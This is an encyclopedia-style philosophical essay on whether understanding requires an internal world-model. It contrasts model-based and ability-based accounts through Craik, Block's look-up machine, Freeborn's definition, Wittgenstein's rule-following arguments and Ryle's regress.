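# Does understanding require an internal model of the world?

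## What is being asked when we ask whether understanding needs a world-model?

Whether understanding requires a world-model is a question in epistemology, the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. A world-model is, roughly, a structure inside a person, an animal or a machine that mirrors some part of the world and affects what its owner does. Many philosophers and psychologists, following Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal, hold that to understand something is to have a working model of it. Others, whose best-known forebear is Ludwig Wittgenstein, take understanding to be an ability, whatever produces it. Still others think it is possible to have either a model or understanding without the other. "Understanding" and "model" each have several meanings, and much of the dispute depends on which ones people have in mind.

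*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far a dropped object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a look-up table, a stored list of past observations that gives one distance for each time, with nothing linking the entries. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the inputs right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which slowed the real objects whose falls are recorded in the table.

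Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which program better understands falling. Dr Benchmark thinks a good score is at least part of what understanding is, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures something about the process that produces the distances. They agree about the scores and about how each program works, so running the test again would not settle their disagreement, which is about what understanding is.

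Most people probably prefer EQUATION, but they can do so without agreeing with Dr Decode that inner structure is what matters. Someone who cares only about performance can prefer it too, provided that performance includes cases outside the stored list. For 2.5 seconds, for example, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has entries only for whole seconds.

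### Understanding

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The system may be a person, a program, a person with pencil and paper, or a whole scientific community. The target may be a subject (falling bodies, English syntax), an event, or someone's state of mind. A claim about understanding needs to specify both, because changing either can change the answer. For example, EQUATION might count as understanding how medium-sized objects fall in a vacuum but not how a feather falls in a garden.

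Philosophers usually start from the commonsense thought that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. This separates understanding from merely knowing facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. Since one can see more or fewer of the connections, understanding comes in degrees. Catherine Elgin describes a second-grader who believes that humans descended from apes. A biologist would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Yet the child has some grasp of evolution, and understands it better than a child who thinks humans did not evolve. Philosophers dispute whether a false belief can be central to real understanding, as Elgin thinks it can, but they mostly accept that understanding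 can be shallow or deep.

The word also covers several different achievements. A householder who grasps that faulty wiring burned the house down understands *why* it burned. Even this kind of understanding raises the question of how much one must grasp. According to the philosopher Bradford Skow, someone may know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red, because they have no idea how acid does that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) counters with the case of a cook with watering eyes, who seems to understand perfectly well that the onions are to blame without knowing any of the chemistry. Perhaps the cook understands a little, and a chemist understands more.

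Understanding *how to do* something is different. Many people ride bicycles well and think they also understand how the pedals drive the bicycle forward. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people are often badly wrong in such beliefs, but these mistakes don't stop them from riding well. His work is also a reason to distrust the feeling of understanding, which the philosopher Henk de Regt argues is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

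Understanding a *word* means being competent with its meaning, which philosophers of language tend to study separately from the understanding of house fires. Understanding a *person* may require something else. Suppose a psychologist maps exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another. A long line of thinkers about history and culture, from Giambattista Vico to R. G. Collingwood, would say the psychologist still lacks a grasp of how the world looked to Lincoln. So a claim about models could easily be true of understanding house fires but false of understanding words or people.

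### Two accounts and two optional extras

On a model-based account, "seeing how things hang together" consists in having the right inner structure. Dr Decode holds an account of this kind, on which EQUATION has understanding and LOOK-UP does not, because only EQUATION contains an explicit representation of how distance depends on time. A deeper structure means more understanding. A model that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's laws of the planets, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. But if a brain scan revealed something corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation in a person who constantly misapplied it, few would credit that person with understanding gravitation. The structure therefore also seems to need some effect on what its owner does.

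An ability-based account starts from that effect. It holds that understanding consists in what one can do, and that the inner workings matter only as the means. The abilities that philosophers propose include making predictions, solving problems and answering counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if things were different. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The verdict about the programs then depends on which abilities count, because the 83% favours LOOK-UP and the untried inputs favour EQUATION. But we observe only a finite number of performances and infer the ability from them, and the inference can be wrong when, say, a student or a program has prepared for exactly those questions. Even someone who holds this account may then want to look inside, though only for evidence of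 the ability. Some philosophers combine the accounts and require both the structure and the ability.

Chen and colleagues add two optional requirements that can be attached to either account. The first concerns causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Conversations with a different but very similar Alex would have left the program in exactly the same state, but they never took place. Anyone who thinks the program understands only the Alex it has dealt with is treating history as part of understanding. History could even help LOOK-UP, since real measurements would tie its table to real falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. The second requirement concerns felt experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner observes that when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, the mother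 means that the girl has not yet been through something, not that she has the word wrong. This requirement does not readily settle whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands, since neither stored lists nor inner formulas give any sign of feeling.

### Representations and world-models

Model-based accounts rely on the notion of a representation, an inner state that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. A car's fuel gauge illustrates the idea. The needle stands for the level of petrol in the tank, and if it sticks at half while the tank runs dry, it is wrong. This possibility of error distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not an error. One common explanation of the difference is that the gauge has the function of indicating petrol because someone built it for that,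 and that evolution or learning can give an inner state a function in a similar way.

The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the vehicle of understanding from its object. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding the streets, but the streets are what one understands. The distinction matters to the dispute because representations may not be the only vehicles. Somebody might learn how a mechanism works by pushing and pulling at it, and grasp the connections directly, forming an inner map later or not at all.

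"World-model" is harder to define because people use it for so many things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive models of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu also notes that one can view even a policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, as implicitly containing a model of the world. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that people may call a program a world-model because it generates realistic video, even though it cannot predict the effects of any particular action, while they may consider a small program that plans well in a simplified setting not general enough for the name. Some researchers want a model mainly for interpreting the present situation and others mainly for forecasting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World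 Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tries to settle this disagreement by putting interpretation first.

Chen and colleagues quote a tighter definition by the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, in which a world-model is an inner structure that mirrors entities, relations and processes in the world and affects what its owner does. A world-model of an epidemic, for instance, would preserve the facts about who is near whom and who can infect whom.

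Both halves of the definition matter, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, show how one might test for them. They imagine a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. The network mirrors the room if some simple calculation on its inner activity gives the robot's place on a floor plan. The calculation has to be simple because a complicated enough one could extract a floor plan from almost anything, and its success would then be due to the calculation rather than the network. An equally simple calculation on the raw camera images should also fail to give the robot's place, since otherwise the network has added nothing. These conditions exclude look-up tables that perform perfectly. A table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe could predict the next board every time, but Li and colleagues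 see no use in crediting it with a model of the game.

The other half, the effect on behaviour, needs its own test, since a network might hold an accurate floor plan in one part and control the motors entirely from another. The test is to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found, in a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. So the network was using the unit, at least for the tone of what it wrote.

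Most of the trouble comes from another ambiguity, about who can use the model. In the weak sense, a model is any inner state or policy from which an observer could recover facts about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues use this sense in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They treat an agent purely as a policy, offer it either-or goals, and infer from each choice which alternative is more likely to succeed. From enough choices, they can calculate roughly how likely each action is to have each result in the agent's environment, and they prove that this works for any agent that is good enough at goals with several steps. They add that the proof does not show what the agent knows, or that it uses the model for planning or anything else.

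In the strong sense, a model is an inner structure that the agent itself can consult or run to work out what would happen. A chess program that tries out moves on an internal board before choosing one has such a model of chess. The floor plan inside the vacuum cleaner falls between the two senses. It guides the motors, but it need only record where the robot is, not where it would end up if it turned left.

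In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they help to answer. A look-up table ranks lowest. We can use a map of the solar system to find which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, to predict where Mercury will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes the forces can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell also raises an unsolved problem. A map is useful only to someone who can read it, and it is unclear what reads the maps inside a head.

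The falling-object programs show how much the weak and strong senses of "model" differ. Anyone who plots LOOK-UP's entries will see that distance grows roughly with the square of the time, and can estimate g from the curve. LOOK-UP therefore contains a model of falling in the weak sense, although it cannot do the plotting itself. EQUATION calculates each distance from the relation, and if its user replaces 9.8 with 1.6, it gives distances for the Moon. This is close to a model in the strong sense, though a very limited one.

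### Four theses

The question covers four claims about how world-models and understanding are related. The necessity thesis is that nothing understands a target without a world-model of it. A single clear case of understanding without a model would refute it. The sufficiency thesis is that anything with a good enough world-model of a target understands that target. A system that had such a model and still failed to understand would count against this thesis. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses three cases from the philosophical literature to argue against sufficiency, but allows that machines may come to understand by some means other than world-models.

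The identity thesis says that understanding is having a world-model, which is a stronger claim than that a world-model is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. In philosophers' stock example of the difference, even if every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys. A plain model-based account is a version of the identity thesis. An ability-based account rejects identity but can still accept that a world-model is necessary. Any finite table runs out of entries, so perhaps nothing could answer enough new questions about falling without containing something like the formula. Understanding would then be the ability to answer such questions, and the model would be a necessary means to that ability.

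The last claim, the independence thesis, is that understanding and world-models are unrelated, so having a model makes understanding no more likely and no deeper. A pair of counterexamples is not enough to establish this. Exercise is closely related to health, even though some people who never exercise are healthy and some who exercise are ill.

Each of these theses changes with the sense of "model". The claim that understanding requires a model sets a low bar in the weak sense, which even LOOK-UP satisfies, but a high one in the strong sense, where anything that understands must be able to work out for itself what would happen. The claim that having a model is sufficient for understanding is fairly plausible in the strong sense, but in the weak sense it implies that LOOK-UP understands a law it has no means of applying. An argument that proves necessity for weak models and sufficiency for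 strong ones has therefore not shown, for either sense, that something understands if and only if it has a model.

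## Why do many hold that to understand something is to have a model of it?

The modern form of the idea that people think by running models in their heads comes from Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) wanted to explain how thought can predict events. Suppose an engineer needs to know whether a bridge will carry a train. The engineer could build the bridge and send a train across, but instead translates both into symbols, such as figures for loads and lengths, and works from those to other symbols, such as a figure for the strain in a girder. The engineer then translates back, by building to the design or by recognising that the finished bridge matches the prediction. This gives much the same answer as the experiment would have, although the engineer worked with symbols rather than an actual bridge.

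Craik pointed out that machines could already do this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies to match the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Craik called something a model if it has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning only that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He hypothesized that nervous systems do the same. The sense organs turn outside events into patterns of nerve activity, and these patterns interact to produce others, which set off the muscles. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions could try out several courses of action in the model and choose the best without suffering the consequences of the bad ones, much as the designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a small ship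 in a tank. This is a model in the strong sense, since the animal itself runs it.

Craik proposed a theory of thought, and he admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty. The claim that understanding consists in having such a model goes further. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird went part of the way in *Mental Models* (1983), a theory of how people follow descriptions and draw conclusions from them. Suppose someone hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the cup. According to Johnson-Laird, the hearer builds a small mental layout of the three objects and sees from it that the fork is to the left of the cup, without applying any rule of logic. A careful reasoner then looks for a different layout that fits the description but not the conclusion.

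Newman (2013), in *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, uses mental models to distinguish understanding an explanation from knowing it. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The molecules strike the container wall, each impact changes a molecule's momentum, the impacts together exert a force, and that force divided by the wall's area is the pressure. A student who has memorised these steps in order has a model of a sort, and knows the explanation. On Newman's view, to understand it the student must also infer each step from what came before, for instance by using Newton's second law to get from a change of momentum to a force.

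Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations in which it stands. Effects depend on their causes, but not all dependence is causal. Xanthippe's becoming a widow depends on the death of Socrates, though arguably not as an effect depends on a cause. One can picture such a model as a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it. A missing arrow is also informative, because it marks two things as independent. Understanding comes in degrees because accuracy and comprehensiveness do. The two can conflict, and a simplified model that gets some details wrong may still increase understanding by covering more of the network.

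Dellsén stays neutral on whether Craik and Johnson-Laird are right about the mind. "Grasp" stands for whatever relation people have to their models, and having a set of beliefs that describes the model would be enough. One can therefore accept a model-based account without believing that brains contain working replicas of things like bridges. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, keep the central idea but object that the definition does not tie the dependencies a scientist grasps closely enough to scientific models, and that it leaves out the scientist's awareness of those models' limits.

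### Counterfactual questions and endless new cases

One argument for these accounts starts from a test that the philosopher James Woodward proposed. As Chen and colleagues explain, Woodward thinks that talk of "seeing" how things connect comes down to an ability to answer counterfactual questions. The argument runs:

1. Anyone who understands a system can say, over some range of cases, what would happen if parts of it were different.
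2. Most of those cases have never occurred, so a memory of what has happened cannot supply the answers.
3. A model of how the parts depend on one another can supply them, and nothing else can.
4. So anyone who understands a system has such a model.

The gas example shows how a model does this. The explanation Newman discusses leads to the equation PV = ⅔NE, where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and E their average energy of motion. Halving the container's volume would double the pressure if nothing else changed. Changing the container's colour would not affect the pressure, since colour is not in the equation. A record of which things usually occur together is not enough to predict the effects of such changes. Barometers fall before storms, for example, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

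The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing but a model could supply the answers. Even if that is true, the argument supports only the necessity thesis, that understanding requires a model, and an ability-based account can accept that.

A related argument turns on the limits of memory:

1. A learner meets a finite number of cases and has finite storage.
2. Some learners nonetheless deal correctly with an endless supply of new cases.
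3. Stored answers cannot cover these, so such learners must have captured regularities that run through the cases.
4. To capture the regularities of a domain is to have a model of it.
5. So such learners have models.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the history of astronomy to show what capturing a regularity involves. Tycho Brahe had accurate positions for Mars and could fill in the gaps between them, while Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Brahe's list gets longer with every night of observation. Kepler's ellipse takes a few numbers however many nights it covers, plus a small correction for each night's error. Information theory gives this a precise form. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list some data D outright, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the number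 needed to record whatever H leaves unsettled. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Freeborn warns that compression is not enough for understanding, because a learner can compress the wrong thing. A program that recognises cows by the grass behind them has found a regularity in its photographs, but that regularity won't help it recognise a cow on a beach.

The inference from regularities to models is also secure only for models in the weak sense. A learner might exploit a regularity by following a simple rule of action, without having a model in the strong sense.

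### Block's look-up machine

In both arguments, understanding needs a model to achieve its results. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that the inner workings would matter even if the results were the same. He considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so two parties could type only a finite number of conversations in that time. A large team of programmers works out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them all on tape.

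When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. The judge could teach the machine a new card game and then play a hand with it, because the tape includes conversations in which Aunt Bertha learns that game. The machine also passes Woodward's test, for any question that fits into the hour. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any good pun it makes came from one of the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board.

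Block's subject is intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, but the same argument applies to understanding:

1. A machine could match a person in everything it says and would say, merely by searching a stored list.
2. The person understands the conversation.
3. The machine does not.
4. So understanding depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

This conclusion is weaker than a model-based account because Block rules out only one kind of inner process. He thinks that Martians who behaved as we do would be intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and admits that he cannot say much about what that is. Having a model is an obvious candidate for this richness, but Block does not show that it is the right one.

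Some critics reject the verdict on the machine, or the reason for it. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that nobody need have composed the table's replies. If a program modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table, just as programmers often speed up software by working out results in advance. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. A defender of models can answer that the conversion keeps only the results of the modelling, which was finished before the test began, and that the table cannot do any more of it.

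### How big is the table?

Block roughly estimates the number of possible hour-long conversations. The psychologist George Miller calculated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Even a six-sentence conversation has 10⁹⁰ versions, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark, so that only the judge's sentences add branches, but this still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches for the hour.

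Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a machine that memorized its answers could keep passing a Turing test. Speech carries about 5 bits a word at 200 words a minute, or 1,000 bits a minute. That allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different one-minute conversations, and each further second multiplies the number by roughly 100,000. Even if the machine could store one bit in every cube a Planck length across (about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus), it could pass a test of only about 27 seconds, because some answers in a larger store would be too far away to retrieve in time, even at the speed of light. A machine a mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, could pass a test of 5.6 seconds.

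Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible. His opponents define intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants this but adds that any machine that could physically exist and pass a proper test must be doing something other than reciting stored replies. Both points seem right. The physically impossible machine counts against the view that understanding simply is conversational ability, but it gives no reason to doubt the understanding of a real system that talks sensibly for an hour, since no real system could do that by looking up its replies in a table.

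The numbers also support the argument from finite memory. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) uses them to argue that the human mind cannot be a look-up table, because people hold long conversations with heads much smaller than the universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a further step in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). To explain how a compact program could pass the test, we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this idea interesting but is reluctant to let a program's size decide whether it has a mind.

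Block's machine is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only a model could answer counterfactual questions, but only if we count machines that could not exist. Anything that fits inside the universe does seem to need some compact inner structure to answer a wide enough range of questions. If so, the necessity thesis would depend on what is physically possible rather than on what the word "understanding" means. Its defenders would still have to show that the structure is a model in the strong sense.

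### Who reads the model?

Mitchell's question about what reads the maps inside a head leads to an old objection. If understanding a town takes an inner map, understanding that map seems to take another map, and so on without end. Putting a little map-reader inside the head does not help, because the map-reader's understanding would also need explaining.

Craik's scheme contains the usual answer, that nothing reads the model. The tide predictor illustrates this poorly because a person has to look at its output. But Craik also mentions the anti-aircraft predictor, which calculated where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Some of these predictors turned the gun through motors, so nobody had to interpret the result. Similarly, in Craik's account, the last patterns of nerve activity act directly on the muscles.

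Newman describes how the middle of the process could also run without a reader. On this account, a mental model consists of if–then rules. One rule might be that if molecules strike a wall, they exert a force on it, and another that if a force acts over an area, there is pressure. When the "then" part of one rule matches the "if" part of another, a linking rule lets the first activate the second. Matching is mechanical and takes no understanding. Newman adds that each rule becomes active only when it reaches a threshold, and concedes that how the mind sets these thresholds is mysterious.

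This stops the regress, because something can use a model without first understanding it. But it makes the model's role harder to separate from that of ability. If using a model comes down to states that trigger other states and finally an action, one can ask whether this is understanding because the states resemble the world or because they lead to the right action.

### Which inner structures count?

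Craik's definition of a model is broad. He observes that water draining from a pool and electric charge leaving a cat's fur follow parallel courses, so the pool fits his definition, but nobody thinks it understands the cat. Chen and colleagues consider it a major challenge for model-based accounts to say which inner properties matter.

One answer, from Pesonen's *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, is that a model represents something insofar as its user can draw inferences about that thing from the model. The model does not have to be accurate. Ecologists, for example, learn from simple predator-prey equations that leave out much of what happens to real animals. On this view, the pool no longer counts as a model of cats, because nothing uses it to draw conclusions about them. But Pesonen accepts that almost anything can represent almost anything if it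 suits the user's purpose, so a model's structure matters much less than it did for Craik.

Freeborn's definition gives structure and use a part each. It concerns what Freeborn calls systematic understanding, and it applies to people, machines and organisations alike. An agent S systematically understands a property p of a target T to the extent that:

1. S contains a part, M, that is an adequate model of some aspect of T.
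2. M systematically tracks p without memorising it.
3. Bridge principles connect the terms of M to those of T.
4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

Freeborn's example is a physics student with pen and paper and a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive substance. The property being modelled is the number of nuclei that have not yet decayed at each moment. The student's model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is that number, t is the time and λ is a constant, which means that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. Half of any sample decays in about 2.55 minutes, so the student can work out that one sixteenth will be left after four such periods, or 10.2 minutes.

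A model is *adequate* if it predicts p accurately enough for the agent's purposes, and does so because it represents some real features of the target. It can still misrepresent other features. For example, the equation describes a smooth decline, although nuclei decay at random moments, but this hardly matters in a large sample.

*Tracking* requires that relations within the model correspond to relations within the target. To check that the agent has not just memorised p, Freeborn suggests changing things that make no difference to p, such as the instrument that measures the sample, and seeing whether the predictions stay about the same. The shortest description of its method should also not grow in proportion to the number of examples the agent has met. Block's table would cope with any rewording of a question, because the programmers provided for every wording, so it fails only the test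 of length.

The *bridge principles* determine what the model is about. For the student, N stands for the number of nuclei in this sample, t stands for time on the laboratory clock, and a separate measurement of the half-life fixes λ. Freeborn requires these links to be in place beforehand, so that an observer can't choose them later to make the predictions come out right. They must also operate in the normal course of things and belong to the agent's own competence. This rules out the pool, because its water level stands for the charge on a cat only if some observer decides to read it that way.

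*Derivation* means that the agent has a fixed procedure for getting from a situation to a claim about p, such as solving the equation in the student's case. If researchers build a separate tool to extract information from a system, their findings are evidence about M, but the tool's work is not part of the system's understanding. A model in the weak sense is therefore not enough. This requirement does not start a regress, because the agent only has to carry out the procedure.

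The definition still requires less than Craik's model, because the procedure may predict an outcome from a situation without trying out alternatives. Meeting the definition also does not guarantee that a system will pass Woodward's test. Freeborn distinguishes predicting p after *observing* that X has the value x, written P(p | X = x), from predicting p after someone *sets* X to x, written P(p | do(X = x)), and leaves causal understanding for later work. A system that forecasts storms from barometer readings might meet all four conditions and still predict a storm when someone pushes the needle down.

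Freeborn argues that present deep-learning systems often meet the conditions, though in a fragmented way, and that much human understanding is tacit. A physicist can catch a ball without solving equations, but Freeborn assumes that the physicist's brain stores an implicit model of the ball's path. We observe only the catch, however. Without separate evidence of the model, someone with an ability-based account can say that the physicist understands how balls move, in the sense that matters for catching them, because the physicist can catch them.

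## Can understanding be an ability with no model behind it?

The best-known argument for treating understanding as an ability concerns a pupil learning to write numbers. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who writes out the numbers from 0 to 9, guides the pupil's hand and then lets the pupil go on alone. If all goes well, the pupil continues correctly into the tens and hundreds. At some stage we say that the pupil understands the system, although nobody can name the number at which the understanding began.

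Wittgenstein questions the idea that understanding a number series is an inner state that produces the right answers, and that writing the numbers only applies it. He points out that people can all understand a series without any one thing going through all their minds. Suppose someone writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an onlooker exclaims "Now I can go on!" The onlooker may have tried out formulas and found that aₙ = n² + n − 1 fits, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so that the next number is 29 + 12 = 41. Someone else might simply recognise the series, or feel that it is easy and write 41.

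Having the formula in mind is not enough either, since it could occur to someone who doesn't know how to use it. The formula helps the onlooker only because of having learned algebra and used such formulas before. Even a trained person might apply an instruction in an unexpected way. Wittgenstein's pupil practises adding 2 with numbers up to 1000, then continues 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil sincerely claims to have gone on in the same way. The pupil has taken "add 2" as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and everything the pupil wrote during practice fits both instructions.

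A further instruction would not remove the problem. Wittgenstein describes a chart with written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. People normally read straight across, but someone could read along a slant, and if we added arrows to show the right way, someone could misread the arrows. The argument is roughly this:

1. People can apply any picture, formula or instruction in more than one way.
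2. So having one in mind does not settle whether a person will go on correctly.
3. Adding another to explain the first does not settle it, because people can misapply that one too.
4. People can also go on correctly with nothing of the kind in mind.
5. So understanding the series does not consist in having such a thing in mind.

Wittgenstein suggests that "understand" works more like "can" or "is able to", and that understanding a number series means having mastered a technique. We say that people can play chess even when they are not making a move.

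The argument is convincing against the view that understanding is a conscious formula or image. It is weaker against a model like Craik's, which acts directly on the muscles, so nobody has to read it or can misread it. But a mechanism that produced 1004 would run just as smoothly as one that produced 1002. We can call the first one faulty only by comparing its results with what people who have mastered addition would write. A defender of models can accept this and say that the pupil has a working model of the wrong rule, but we would still have discovered the mistake from what the pupil did.

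### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the "intellectualist legend", the idea that to act intelligently is first "to do a bit of theory and then to do a bit of practice" (quoted in Kremer, 2017, *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*). Ryle objected that people can also theorise well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of theorising, that act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates this with an instruction manual. To follow it, one must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If those skills required manuals too, there would have to be manuals for reading the manuals, and so on without end.

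Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Adding more truths of the same kind will not help, so Ryle concludes that to know a rule of inference is to be able to infer.

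Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, roughly the knowledge that a certain way of doing it is a way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that Ryle's regress argument needs two premises: that doing something always uses knowledge of how to do it, and that using knowledge of a fact requires first contemplating that fact. Stanley and Williamson answer that the first premise is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red, but need not intentionally contemplate it. If the contemplation is not intentional, it requires no know-how, and the regress stops. Carl Ginet had already rejected the second premise. People leaving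 a room turn the knob and push because they know that this opens the door, and they do it without putting the thought into words.

This seems a good reply to the regress as it stands, although some scholars think Ryle wanted to establish only what Ginet grants, that people can act intelligently without consulting a theory. Brian Weatherson has also revised the argument so that it does not depend on intention. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car can be intelligent without being intentional. Using the right knowledge at the right moment can be intelligent in the same way, and would then require its own know-how.

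Stanley answers that automatic mechanisms apply the knowledge. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this cannot adequately explain skilled action. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), objects that such a mechanism leaves its own success unexplained, and asks why we should posit inner knowledge of truths if it does not explain what we introduced it to explain. Stanley can reply that Ryle faces the same problem, because if using knowledge of facts is an action that takes skill, then using a skill should be one too.

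Ryle also has an argument that does not involve a regress. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim." The beginner now knows a relevant fact but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson say that someone who can swim knows such facts under a "practical mode of presentation", which many critics find obscure. Carlotta Pavese makes the idea clearer by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. On this view, anyone who represents swimming practically is able to swim.

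That brings the two sides close together, since both now hold that only people with the ability know how to swim. It also supports model-based accounts less than one might expect, because a program of strokes and breaths can guide a swimmer without mirroring anything about water or enabling the swimmer to work out what would happen in a stronger current.

### Skill as understanding

Ryle's opponents could admit that skill needs no theory but deny that skill is a form of understanding. Several philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from careful description of experience, hold that it is. *The Unity of Understanding* (Bengson 2017) cites Martin Heidegger's claim that practical skill has "its own kind of sight" and Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that "It is the body that understands." In Heidegger's best-known example, a carpenter who is hammering well attends to the work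 and hardly notices the hammer until something goes wrong with it.

Hubert Dreyfus developed this into an account of expertise. A learner driver may follow a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear to suit the hill and the traffic, without any rule in mind. Dreyfus argued that such experts respond directly to the situation rather than following the learner's rules unconsciously. He contrasted this kind of coping with detached, conceptual thought. Heidegger may not have made the same contrast, since on another reading he thought that a single form of understanding underlies both hammering and theorising.

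Descriptions of experience are good evidence that expert drivers do not consciously consult rules, but we can learn little from them about what happens in drivers' brains, because people are unaware of most of it.

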